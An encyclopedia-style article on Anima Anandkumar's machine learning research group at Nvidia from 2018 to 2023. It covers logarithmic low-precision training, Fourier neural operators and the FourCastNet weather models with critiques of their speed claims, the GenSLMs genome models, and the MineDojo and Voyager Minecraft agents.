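# Anima Anandkumar at Nvidia: the machine learning research group, 2018 to 2023

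## How Nvidia set up the group and what it was for

Anima Anandkumar is a computer scientist and the Bren Professor of Computing at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). From 2018 to 2023 she also worked for Nvidia, a California company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, and developers now train most AI models on them. At Nvidia, Anandkumar started a machine learning research group and led it until she left. She and her colleagues worked on the weather model FourCastNet, the genome models GenSLMs, and Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft.

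A chip maker has a practical reason to pay for this kind of research. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers with rows and columns, and GPUs are very good at it. In SuperDataScience's *Machine Learning at NVIDIA* (2021), a podcast interview, Anandkumar named this match between GPUs and neural networks as one of the conditions for the rise of deep learning, along with large datasets. Nvidia would want to know early if researchers moved to another kind of arithmetic, since a chip takes years to design, and Anandkumar had spent much of the decade before 2018 arguing that matrices were not enough.

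Her argument came from her work on topic modelling at the University of California, Irvine, where she became an assistant professor in 2010. Topic modelling means finding the subjects of a large collection of unlabelled documents. A standard approach counts how often each pair of words occurs together and puts the counts in a matrix, but a pair can leave the topic unclear. In a 2023 podcast for the computing society ACM, she gave the example of "apple", which may be a fruit or a company. Adding "orange" does not settle it, because Orange is also a company. If "banana" appears in the same text too, the topic is almost certainly fruit.

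Counts of word triples need a cube of numbers instead of a grid. An array with any number of dimensions is called a tensor. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs and a trillion ordered triples. Anandkumar contributed algorithms that extract the topics without ever writing the whole cube into memory. She told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Researcher Giving Her Field Its Bitter Medicine*, that a psychometrics paper had proposed tensor operations in 1927, when there was neither the data nor the computing power to use them.

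According to Packt Hub, Anandkumar joined Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, as a principal scientist in November 2016 and helped launch SageMaker, its service for building machine learning models. She also helped build her tensor method into Amazon's tool for detecting topics in text. Caltech gave her the Bren chair in 2017, while she was still at Amazon, so she had already combined a professorship with a company job before Nvidia hired her.

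### The Santa Clara lab

On 29 November 2018 NVIDIA (2018) announced a "core AI/ML lab" in Santa Clara, headed by Anandkumar. She set out its programme, arguing that data and computing power had taken deep learning a long way but that the next advance needed new algorithms. She wanted to know whether researchers could replace linear algebra with tensor algebra, whether that could run on Nvidia's tensor cores, and what new network designs would follow. Tensor cores are circuits inside the company's GPUs that, despite the name, multiply matrices.

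In the announcement, she said of Nvidia's priorities, "Here research drives products rather than the other way." Her examples were CUDA, the software that lets programmers use GPUs for general computing, and ray tracing, a way of drawing scenes by following the paths of light. Both started as research projects. Her remark shows what she expected the lab to be for, but it is weak evidence of how Nvidia chose its projects, because she was a new hire speaking in her employer's publicity.

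The lab belonged to Nvidia's research division under Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist. Nvidia had already put other academics in charge of labs. Dieter Fox, a roboticist at the University of Washington, led one in Seattle, Sanja Fidler of the University of Toronto led one in Toronto, and Gal Chechik, who had spent years at Google Brain, led one in Israel. Nvidia hired Fidler in the same year as Anandkumar and on a similar footing, but Fidler stayed much longer. She was vice president of AI research when she announced her departure after eight years at the company, BetaKit reported in *U of T prof Sanja Fidler leaves as Nvidia's VP of AI research*.

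Anandkumar's CV lists her as director of AI research from 2018 to 2022 and senior director from 2022 to 2023. "Director" was a management rank in research, not a board seat. Brucek Khailany, who ran Nvidia's chip design research group, also held that rank.

### Two employers

Academics were arguing about joint university and company posts like hers while Nvidia was setting up the lab. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) described Facebook's version, "dual affiliation". The company had hired at least a dozen AI researchers who kept their university jobs. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, spent 80% of his time at the company. Ben Recht of Berkeley and two other professors attacked the arrangement in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", arguing that it harmed students and held back research.

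It is not known how Anandkumar split her week between her two employers. Jon Krohn, the host of SuperDataScience, asked her in May 2021 whether she gave a certain number of days to each. She gave no number, but talked about open research at both places and projects that ran separately and sometimes overlapped. She also said that remote meetings during the pandemic had made it easier to keep up with all of them. Years later, in New India Abroad's *Indian American professor Anima Anandkumar on developing AI for new scientific discoveries*, she said only that she had divided her time between company and campus and had always been in academia.

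The author lists of her papers are more informative about how the arrangement worked. Two of these papers are about a training algorithm named Madam. The first, *Learning compositional functions via multiplicative weight updates* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), had four authors from Caltech, one from Nvidia, and Anandkumar, who gave both affiliations. Jiawei Zhao, her doctoral student at Caltech, led the sequel, which was on hardware. He and Anandkumar were its only Caltech authors, and six of his co-authors were Nvidia staff, including Dally. The theory came mostly from Caltech, and Nvidia supplied the people who could design a circuit for it.

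Anandkumar described the exchange in similar terms in Carnegie Council's *The Trinity of AI, Yoga, & Tensors, with Anima Anandkumar* (2022). Caltech had the specialists in physics, chemistry and biology, and Nvidia had the large-scale computing that some research needed, because certain behaviour of neural networks appears only in large ones. Being at Nvidia also let her contribute to hardware design. In the same interview she called the gap in resources between companies and universities a big bottleneck, and she supported the National AI Research Resource, a US government plan for shared research computing. A post like hers presumably narrowed the gap only for one professor's students.

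Publications and students were probably part of what Nvidia gained by letting Anandkumar keep her professorship instead of hiring her outright. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that researchers who leave universities for industry permanently publish, on average, 65% fewer papers a year and patent 530% more. A company that wants to be visible in open research therefore has some reason to let professors keep their university posts. This does not answer Recht's objection about whose problems get studied. In a Harvard Business School study of AI researchers with two affiliations, Yue (2023) describes how a firm may pull research towards its own applied problems but also brings money, data, engineers and problems that an academic would not otherwise have met. Zhao's hardware paper fits both parts of this description.

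### People and projects

Any list of the group's members is a reconstruction. Neither the 2018 announcement nor Anandkumar's CV includes a staff list or a headcount. (Fidler's Toronto lab, for comparison, grew to just over 80 people.) The best available guide is the names that recur among the co-authors in the CV's selected publications, and these fall into rough clusters:

- **Robots and software agents.** Yuke Zhu is on sixteen of the listed papers, most of them in this area. Linxi Fan worked with him on several, including Voyager.
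- **Generative models**, which produce images, molecules and the like. Weili Nie is on ten papers, mostly of this kind, some of them with De-An Huang and Chaowei Xiao.
- **Neural operators**, networks that learn a map from one function to another, for example from today's temperature field to tomorrow's. Kamyar Azizzadenesheli and Jean Kossaifi are the recurring names.

The co-author clusters are better evidence of who worked with Anandkumar than of who reported to her. Azizzadenesheli was publishing with her in 2016, two years before the lab existed. Zhiding Yu joined Nvidia in 2018 and is on eight of the listed papers, but he places himself in a different Nvidia group, Learning and Perception, on *Zhiding's Homepage*.

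In May 2021, Anandkumar described the team's aim as moving from systems that do one narrow task to systems that can cope with unfamiliar ones. One project trained a four-legged robot in simulation, starting on a slow treadmill and working up to a skateboard, and the team transferred the learned skills to the physical robot. Another, Bongard-LOGO, tested whether a program can learn a visual concept from a few drawings, as people easily do.

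By 2023 Anandkumar was talking about foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. She told ACM that she hoped for a single one that could understand several sciences. She still promoted tools for tensor algebra, the main aim in 2018. These included TensorLy, a free software library for tensor calculations that she had developed with Kossaifi and others, and Nvidia's Minkowski Engine, which handles tensors made up mostly of zeros. But tensor algebra was now one of several lines of work, and the group's best-known projects were on other subjects.

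### Training with logarithms

The project closest to Nvidia's main business was about how chips represent numbers. Computers usually store a fractional number in floating point, as an exponent, which sets the scale, and a mantissa, which holds the digits. Training traditionally uses 32 bits per number. Using fewer bits saves energy and memory but makes rounding coarser.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *LNS-Madam*, a paper that appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Computers* in 2022, threw the mantissa away. In their 8-bit format one bit holds the sign, and the other seven hold a whole number k between 0 and 127. Leaving aside a scale factor that groups of numbers share, the stored value is

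x = ± 2^(k/8)

Each storable number is therefore about 9% larger than the one before. Multiplication takes very little computation, because the chip only has to add the k's. For example, 4 has k = 16 and 8 has k = 24; the sum is 40, and 2^(40/8) is 32. Addition is harder, because to add up a list of products, the hardware must first turn each one back into an ordinary number, using a bit shift for the whole part of k/8 and a table of eight constants for the remainder.

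Learning is the harder problem, because a network learns by making many small changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Gradient descent, the standard method, adds or subtracts an amount without accounting for how large the weight already is. If that amount is 0.1, a weight of 1 should become 1.1, and the chip rounds it to 1.09, the next storable value above 1. A weight of 64 should become 64.1, but the next storable value above 64 is about 69.8, so the chip rounds back to 64 and loses the change, and the same happens at the following updates.

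Multiplying by 1.1 instead again moves the weight of 1 to 1.09. The weight of 64 should become 70.4, which rounds to 69.8. Both weights move exactly one step because the chip stores each weight's logarithm, and multiplying by 1.1 adds the same amount to each logarithm.

Madam, the algorithm from the 2020 paper, makes multiplicative changes of this kind. It is a version of Adam, a widely used training method, and Bernstein and colleagues had already pointed out that it suited weights in logarithmic form. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to low precision and proved a bound on the expected rounding error for each type of update:

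- gradient descent: (√d / γ) · ‖log₂(|W| − η∇W)‖
- multiplicative update: (√d · η / γ) · ‖∇W‖

Here W is the list of weights, d is the number of weights, ∇W is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and γ is the number of steps per doubling (8 in the format above). Only the first bound depends on the size of the weights. Both bounds are upper limits, and a higher limit does not prove a larger error, so measured errors are better evidence. When the team trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the multiplicative updates produced much smaller errors.

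These are their results for two networks that classify images (ResNet) and two that process language (BERT). Energy is in millijoules for one forward and one backward pass.

| Network and test | Accuracy, logarithmic 8-bit | Accuracy, floating 8-bit | Accuracy, floating 32-bit | Energy, logarithmic 8-bit | Energy, floating 8-bit | Energy, floating 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.41% | 93.12% | 93.51% | 0.54 | 1.22 | 5.99 |
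| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.14% | 75.83% | 76.38% | 0.99 | 2.25 | 11.03 |
| BERT-base, SQuAD | 88.13% | 88.07% | 88.36% | 7.99 | 18.23 | 89.35 |
| BERT-large, SQuAD | 90.75% | 90.54% | 90.80% | 27.85 | 63.58 | 311.58 |

Compared with 32-bit training, the format loses at most a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy and uses about an eleventh of the energy. The fairer comparison for anyone designing a new chip is with 8-bit floating point, which uses about 2.2 times as much energy as this format.

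The "8-bit" label refers to the forward and backward passes; the weight updates in these runs used 16 bits. When the team cut the updates to 10 bits, Madam degraded far less than Adam on the language tasks, but accuracy on ImageNet fell markedly. With 32-bit updates, the best rival 8-bit integer method slightly beat the logarithmic one on ImageNet, 76.35% to 76.23%. With 16-bit updates, the two integer methods dropped below 75% while the logarithmic one stayed at 76.14%, as expected from the argument about multiplying and adding.

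No one had built the chip. The accuracy figures come from software that imitated the number format, and the energy figures from a simulated circuit design. Nvidia's interest went beyond a publication, since Anandkumar, Dally and four of their co-authors applied for a US patent on training in a logarithmic number system. Neither the paper nor the patent entry in Anandkumar's CV indicates that the format ever reached an Nvidia product.

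## Scientific models: FourCastNet and the genome work with Argonne

The method behind the group's weather model came from Caltech. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) introduced a neural network for solving partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in space and time and which physicists use to describe fluids, heat and waves. Six of the seven authors listed Caltech addresses: Zongyi Li, Nikola Kovachki, Burigede Liu, Kaushik Bhattacharya, Andrew Stuart and Anandkumar. The seventh, Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, was at Purdue University. None of them listed Nvidia, although the team ran its computations on an Nvidia chip.

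A conventional solver divides space into a grid and computes the solution for one case, then has to start again for the next. A neural operator trains on many solved examples, then produces each new solution in one pass through the network. In 2020, Li and colleagues cited several earlier systems, including DeepONet, which Lu Lu, Pengzhan Jin and George Karniadakis described in 2019, and their own graph-based neural operator. Their earlier operator needed a lot of computation because each layer had to compute an integral over the whole domain. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) made that integral fast to compute.

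### Inside a Fourier layer

Take a fluid on a 64 × 64 grid. The network first expands the value at each grid point into 32 numbers, called channels. It then applies four layers, and each layer works like this:

1. A Fourier transform rewrites the field as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad patterns and high frequencies are fine detail.
2. The layer keeps the lowest 12 frequencies in each direction and drops the rest.
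3. It multiplies each remaining frequency by its own matrix of learned weights, which mixes the channels.
4. An inverse transform turns the result back into a field on the grid.
5. The layer adds a local term, which is the original input multiplied at every point by one learned matrix.
6. A nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero.

As a formula:

vₜ₊₁(x) = σ( W vₜ(x) + F⁻¹(R · F vₜ)(x) )

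Here vₜ is the field entering the layer, F is the Fourier transform, R holds the weights for the frequencies, W is the local matrix and σ is the nonlinear function.

Every wave stretches across the whole domain, so a single layer can carry information from one side to the other. Ordinary convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods and need many layers to connect distant points. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) gives this difference as a main reason for working with frequencies. The nonlinear function and the network's final stage restore fine detail lost when the high frequencies are dropped. In one fluid problem, cutting the true solution down to 20 frequencies gave an error of about 2%, while the network reached 1% or less with 12.

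The same weights work on a finer grid because R has an entry for each frequency rather than each grid point. A wave that repeats three times across the domain is the same wave whether the grid samples it at 64 points or 256, so the same weight applies. W treats each point separately, so it also works with any number of points. A convolutional filter three points wide, by contrast, covers a quarter of the distance when the grid becomes four times finer. Li and colleagues trained one network on 64 × 64 grids and ran it at 256 × 256 without retraining. They acknowledge that the coarse data must already contain all the relevant information.

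### How much faster?

Li and colleagues reported that the FNO solved a fluid problem in 0.005 seconds, 440 times faster than a conventional solver, which took 2.2 seconds. Their abstract described this as "up to three orders of magnitude faster". For a task that needed 30,000 solutions, the network took 2.5 minutes and the solver over 18 hours. Generating the training data and training the network took another 12 hours, so the overall speedup on a single task was much smaller than the abstract's figure.

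Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, two Princeton plasma physicists, objected to the comparison itself. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), they argued that a fair test must compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time and use an efficient conventional method. A conventional solver can always run faster on a coarser grid, with more error. The FNO team had used the largest time step that kept the solver stable, but had not coarsened its grid to match the FNO's accuracy.

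When McGreivy and Hakim solved the problem with a different conventional method on a 7 × 7 grid, the network's speed advantage fell to a factor of 7. Even that comparison favored the network, which ran on a GPU while the conventional method ran on a laptop CPU. They found weak baselines in 60 of the 76 papers (79%) that claimed to beat a standard method on fluid equations. In re-tests of ten papers, the standard method did better in seven. The FNO was one of the three exceptions, but its advantage was far less than a thousandfold.

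### FourCastNet

Weather was a natural next target, since forecasting centres use enormous amounts of computing to solve the equations of the atmosphere. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) had thirteen authors from Nvidia, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Caltech, Purdue, Rice and Michigan. Anandkumar was listed last, with both her affiliations.

The team trained the model on ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes it by combining observations with the output of a physics model. FourCastNet used:

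- **Data:** the years 1979 to 2015 for training, in snapshots six hours apart, about 54,000 in all. The team tested it on 2018.
- **Resolution:** 0.25 degrees, or roughly 30 km at the equator, which makes a grid of 720 × 1440 points.
- **Variables:** 20, including winds, temperature, pressure and humidity, at a handful of heights. A separate network estimated rain and snow.
- **Hardware:** 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about 16 hours.

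The model predicts the next snapshot from the current one, six hours ahead, then takes its own prediction as input and repeats. It combines the FNO with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. FourCastNet's grid gives 16,200 patches, or about 262 million pairs, so the team mixed the patches through a Fourier transform, which requires far less additional computation as the number of patches grows. The hybrid seems to depend more on the grid than the FNO does, because the team had to interpolate the model's parameters as well as the data to estimate the computing resources an 18 km version would need.

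Pathak and colleagues compared FourCastNet with ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a physics model that experts had refined for decades. FourCastNet did better on some measures of rain, wind and temperature up to about 48 hours ahead. The two were comparable up to about three days, after which FourCastNet did worse. It also underestimated the highest rainfall values by about 35%, compared with about 15% for IFS. For Hurricane Michael in 2018, it forecast the storm's growth but underestimated a sharp drop in pressure. It could not make live forecasts on its own because it could not turn new observations into a starting state.

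FourCastNet's speed drew the most attention. It produced 100 slightly different versions of a one-day forecast in 7 seconds on one server with four GPUs. The team estimated that IFS would need 984,000 server-seconds for the same forecasts. After adjusting for IFS's finer 18 km grid, the team put FourCastNet at about 45,000 times faster. They noted that this comparison treats a GPU server as equal to one with two ordinary processors, and that IFS was generally more accurate and produced many more variables.

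McGreivy and Hakim's review excluded weather, but its first rule is still a useful check. Pathak and colleagues say that halving the grid spacing of a physics model increases the computation it needs nearly 12-fold. At that rate, IFS would need cells roughly 350 to 400 km wide to use 45,000 times less computation, which is far too coarse to show a hurricane. A fair comparison would therefore reduce the 45,000-fold figure, but it could hardly eliminate FourCastNet's advantage.

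Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) then scaled up training in *FourCastNet*, cutting the training time to 67.4 minutes with 3,072 GPUs on JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer. They reported the speed advantage as 80,000-fold.

### What "first" means

In her Daedalus essay *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, Anandkumar (2026) calls FourCastNet "the first high-resolution, fully AI-based weather model". Researchers had been training neural networks on global weather since at least 2018, and the FourCastNet paper cites many of these earlier models, but they were much coarser. One by Stephan Rasp and Nils Thuerey divided the globe into 32 × 64 cells, and one by Jonathan Weyn and colleagues used a 2-degree grid, eight times coarser than FourCastNet's. FourCastNet was the first with a resolution fine enough for a direct comparison with IFS to make sense.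 It was also the first state-of-the-art AI weather model that outsiders could train for themselves, which Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues later gave as a reason for testing it.

Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed within a year. Anandkumar writes that FourCastNet led both companies to pursue AI weather models, and led ECMWF to run such models beside its own. The order of events is consistent with her claim but does not establish what persuaded either company. Pangu-Weather used a transformer and GraphCast a graph network, so any influence probably came more from FourCastNet's demonstration that AI forecasting could work than from its neural operator. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were also the first to make a strong case for beating IFS well beyond the first few days of a forecast.

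### Storms outside the training data

A model that learns from past weather may fail to forecast weather that has never happened. Climate scientists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested for this failure by withholding the strongest storms from FourCastNet during training and then having the model forecast them. Pedram Hassanzadeh and his coauthor Ashesh Chattopadhyay had worked on the original model.

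The team trained 25 copies, five on each of five datasets. The first dataset was complete. The second left out every snapshot with a tropical storm of about Category 3 or above, which removed a quarter of the data. The third, a control, kept those storms and left out the same amount of other data at random. The last two left out strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. The team tested the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, each with 51 slightly different starting states.

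The copies trained on complete data forecast these storms fairly well, with some underestimation, and so did the controls. The copies trained without strong storms forecast moderate storms where devastating ones occurred, and when the team started them from a storm that was already very strong, they predicted that it would weaken. The controls' success rules out the smaller dataset as an explanation for this failure. All three versions scored about the same on ordinary weather, so the usual global averages would not have revealed the problem.

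Results were better in the regional experiment. Copies trained on strong storms in one ocean could partly forecast them in the other, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms they did about as well as the fully trained model. Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, but they expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way.

Anandkumar accepts the finding. In her essay she writes that models trained purely on data struggle beyond their training range, and she cites the study for the point that "some AI weather models" cannot forecast gray swans. She does not mention there that the model tested was FourCastNet. Her remedy is to build physics into the models. Training can penalize a network whenever its output violates a known equation, and because a neural operator works at any resolution, the penalty can apply on a finer grid than the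 data.

This may not be enough for hurricanes. Sun and colleagues checked a basic balance of forces that holds in a tropical storm above the layer of air nearest the ground:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push of pressure (Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre and g gravity). The right side combines the centrifugal effect of the wind V with the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation, whose strength depends on f. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but the successful copies broke it about as badly as the failed ones. The missing examples therefore look like the main cause of the failures, and enforcing the balance might not make up for them. The team thought it more promising to generate extreme storms with physics models and add them to the training data. Anandkumar's wider programme also combines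 simulations with observations.

She does not address McGreivy and Hakim's criticism in the essay. She repeats that neural operators are "four to six orders of magnitude" faster than numerical solvers in many areas, but it is hard to know how many of those comparisons would satisfy their two rules.

### Earth-2 and FourCastNet 3

Nvidia made the weather work part of Earth-2, a project to build a digital copy of the Earth's climate that it had announced in November 2021. Earth-2 later became a platform of models and software for running forecasts on Nvidia hardware, so the company has a commercial reason to support this research. Nvidia kept developing FourCastNet after Anandkumar left. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) lists seven authors from Nvidia, two from Berkeley, and Anandkumar, now with only her Caltech affiliation.

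The new version, FourCastNet 3, drops the flat map because a rectangular grid stretches the regions near the poles, and the distortion can build up over a long forecast. It replaces ordinary waves with their equivalents on a sphere, and uses four layers that work locally for every one that works on the whole globe. To give probabilities, the model takes random noise as an extra input, so repeated runs produce different plausible futures. The team trained it on groups of 16 such runs. Part of the training score measures whether each forecast has a realistic mix of large and small features, because earlier models tended to produce blurry forecasts.

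Training FourCastNet 3 took about 90,000 GPU-hours in three stages, nearly 90 times as many as the original and mostly on newer chips. Bonev and colleagues report that the model beats ECMWF's ensemble, the standard set of physics-based forecasts, and nearly matches GenCast, Google DeepMind's probabilistic model. Anandkumar writes in her essay that FourCastNet 3 "surpasses traditional and AI-weather models" in skill, speed and stability, but the paper does not support her claim about skill.

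The reported speed-up is also far lower than in 2022. A 15-day forecast takes one minute on a single GPU, compared with about an hour for IFS on 96 ordinary processors, so Bonev and colleagues put the speed-up at about 60 times. Counted per processor, it would be nearly 6,000 times. The figure fell because the measure changed, not because the model became slower. The 2022 estimate counted server time, while this one counts elapsed time, against a physics model on a 9 km grid.

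Outside researchers were still testing FourCastNet 3 in October 2026. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) treats it as one of three leading probabilistic AI models, with GenCast and FGN, and compares them on 178 tropical cyclones. Two operational AI models improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. That is encouraging for extreme weather in general, but a good average over 178 cyclones does not answer the gray swan question, which is about storms beyond anything in the training data.

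### Reading genomes three letters at a time

The genome project started at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, rather than in Anandkumar's group. Arvind Ramanathan, a computational biologist at Argonne, led it. Maxim Zvyagin, Alexander Brace, Kyle Hippe and colleagues published the work in 2022 as GenSLMs, short for genome-scale language models. Nvidia contributed researchers and its Selene supercomputer, which the team used alongside Argonne's Polaris. The University of Chicago, Caltech and the rival chip maker Cerebras also took part.

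A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. GenSLMs treat a gene as the text and use codons as the pieces. A codon is a group of three DNA letters, and most codons stand for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. The gene for the coronavirus's spike protein starts with these 18 letters, which the model reads as six codons:

| Codon | ATG | TTT | GTT | TTT | CTT | GTT |
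|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acid | methionine | phenylalanine | valine | phenylalanine | leucine | valine |

If the third codon changes from GTT to GTC, the protein stays the same, because both code for valine. If it changes to GCT, valine becomes alanine. The first change would be invisible in the input to a model that uses only amino acids, whereas GenSLMs can learn from both. Splitting the letters into threes also makes the sequence a third as long, which helps because these models can process only a limited length at once. *Large language models for biological sequence analysis in infectious disease research* gives the limit for early genome models as 512 to 4,000 pieces. A typical bacterial gene fits within that limit, but a whole coronavirus genome has roughly 10,000 codons and needs a longer window.

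The team first trained models of four sizes, with 25 million, 250 million, 2.5 billion and 25 billion parameters, on about 110 million genes from bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. It then trained them on 1.5 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes. *Protein Set Transformer*, which used the smallest model, describes it as unclear whether this second stage used whole genomes or only the protein-coding parts.

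Descriptions of the result have become stronger over time. Zvyagin and colleagues reported that the models could identify variants of concern quickly and accurately. In *Sequence-based generative AI design of versatile tryptophan synthases*, Théophile Lambert, Amin Tavakoli and colleagues credit the model with predicting a variant's fitness and anticipating new lineages. Anandkumar writes of "predicting coronavirus variants of concern". Recognising a dangerous variant from its sequence is useful, but easier than forecasting which one will spread next. The project won the 2022 Gordon Bell Special Prize for COVID-19 research, an award for work that depends on high-performance computing.

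Lambert, Tavakoli and colleagues later trained the smallest model further on 30,000 versions of the gene for one part of tryptophan synthase, an enzyme that makes an amino acid. Those genes coded for only 22,800 different proteins, so many of them differed only in ways that an amino-acid model could not detect. The team then used the model to generate new versions of the enzyme. In her essay, Anandkumar counts working enzymes among the successes of AI trained on scientific data.

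In 2024 Ramanathan's team, again with Anandkumar as a co-author, presented MProt-DPO, a system that designs proteins by training a language model to prefer candidates that score well in experiments or simulations. It ran at more than a billion billion operations per second on some of the world's largest supercomputers and was a finalist for that year's main Gordon Bell Prize.

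## Language models that act: Minecraft, robot training and theorem proving

While the GenSLMs team was applying language modelling to genes, other researchers at Nvidia were trying to connect language with action. They worked on embodied agents, AI systems that act in a physical or simulated world rather than only producing text. Embodied agents include robots and programs that play video games. Linxi "Jim" Fan and Yuke Zhu, two of Anandkumar's regular co-authors, studied both kinds.

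By 2022 such agents could play some games at champion level, but most learned one narrow task from scratch. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued that a more general agent needs a world with endless possible goals and a large store of knowledge about that world. They chose Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape of blocks, dig up materials, and make tools and buildings. It has no storyline or score, and it had more than 100 million active players, many of whom had posted videos and advice online.

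### MineDojo: a reward learned from YouTube

The team built its simulator on MineRL, an earlier open-source platform for Minecraft research, and added 3,141 tasks. A program can check success in 1,581 of them, such as crafting a gold pickaxe or surviving for a set number of days. The other 1,560 are creative tasks with no simple test, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. The team wrote 216 of these, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and generated the remaining 302 with the language model GPT-3.

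MineDojo also came with a large collection of data:

- more than 730,000 YouTube videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcript
- 6,735 pages from the Minecraft wiki
- more than 340,000 Reddit posts, with 6.6 million comments

The experiments used only the videos. A video shows what happened on a player's screen but not which keys the player pressed, so an agent cannot simply copy it. Fan and colleagues instead used the videos to train a model that evaluates how an agent plays.

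The judge solves a problem in reinforcement learning, the method they used to train their agents. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever raises it. If the reward comes only at the end of a successful attempt, an untrained agent may never receive one. A programmer can write a reward for partial progress on one task, but not for thousands of tasks.

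MineCLIP, the model that scores the agent's play, learned from 640,000 pairs, each made up of a 16-second video clip and the words spoken during it. Training raised its score for matching pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. While the agent plays, MineCLIP scores how well the last 16 video frames match the task, written as a sentence, and this score is the reward. An agent can therefore receive some reward for walking up to a sheep with shears, before it has cut any wool.

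The table gives success rates on the eight tasks that a program could check. The MineCLIP agents also received a reward for final success.

| Task | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
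| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

MineCLIP was clearly much better than rewarding success alone. Fan and colleagues call it competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference, but with only eight tasks and large variation between training runs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. MineCLIP averaged 37% and the hand-written rewards 45%, though MineCLIP did not need a separate reward written for each task.

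The team also tried four creative tasks, and MineCLIP agents succeeded at digging a hole and laying carpet more than 90% of the time. The team used MineCLIP itself to classify attempts as successes or failures. Its classifications of 400 successes and 400 failures agreed almost perfectly with people's, but these tasks were much simpler than the haunted house.

Anandkumar's CV lists an Outstanding Paper Award for MineDojo from the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The group's next Minecraft agent ran on the MineDojo simulator but did not use MineCLIP, the model for judging agents' performance.

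### Voyager: GPT-4 writes the moves

That agent was Voyager, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, did not train a model for it. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, to write short programs that control the character. The programs call ready-made commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item, from a JavaScript library named Mineflayer. Voyager has three parts:

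- **A curriculum.** GPT-4 reads a description of the character's possessions, surroundings, health and past attempts, then proposes the next task. Its standing instruction is to discover as many diverse things as possible.
- **A skill library.** Voyager saves each program that works, along with a description. For a new task it finds the five most relevant programs and shows them to GPT-4.
- **A feedback loop.** Voyager runs each new program and gives GPT-4 the results, including any error messages, so that GPT-4 can revise it.

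Making a stone shovel shows how these fit together:

1. The curriculum proposes the shovel, and GPT-4 writes a program to craft it.
2. The program runs and fails. Messages from the game report that the character is two sticks short, and cannot make sticks because it needs two more planks.
3. GPT-4 receives the messages and adds a check to the program. If there are too few sticks, the program counts the planks. If there are too few planks, it cuts an acacia log, makes planks from it and then makes the sticks.
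4. The new program runs. A second instance of GPT-4 reads the character's state and decides whether the task is complete. If not, it suggests a correction and the loop repeats.
5. After a success, Voyager saves the program, and later programs can call it. If four rounds fail, it asks the curriculum for a different task.

Errors in the code go back to GPT-4 in the same way. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which Minecraft does not have. The program stopped with an error, and GPT-4 changed the item to a wooden axe.

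Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents, and travelled 2.3 times as far. The team also measured how many rounds each agent needed to reach Minecraft's successive levels of tools. These are averages over three runs:

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
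| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, stone tools 8.5 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster. These ratios are less reliable than they look, because ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT were general methods for text tasks that Wang and colleagues had to adapt to Minecraft themselves. AutoGPT's average for wooden tools also has a spread of 72 rounds on either side. The team did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen image, because those have to solve a harder control problem.

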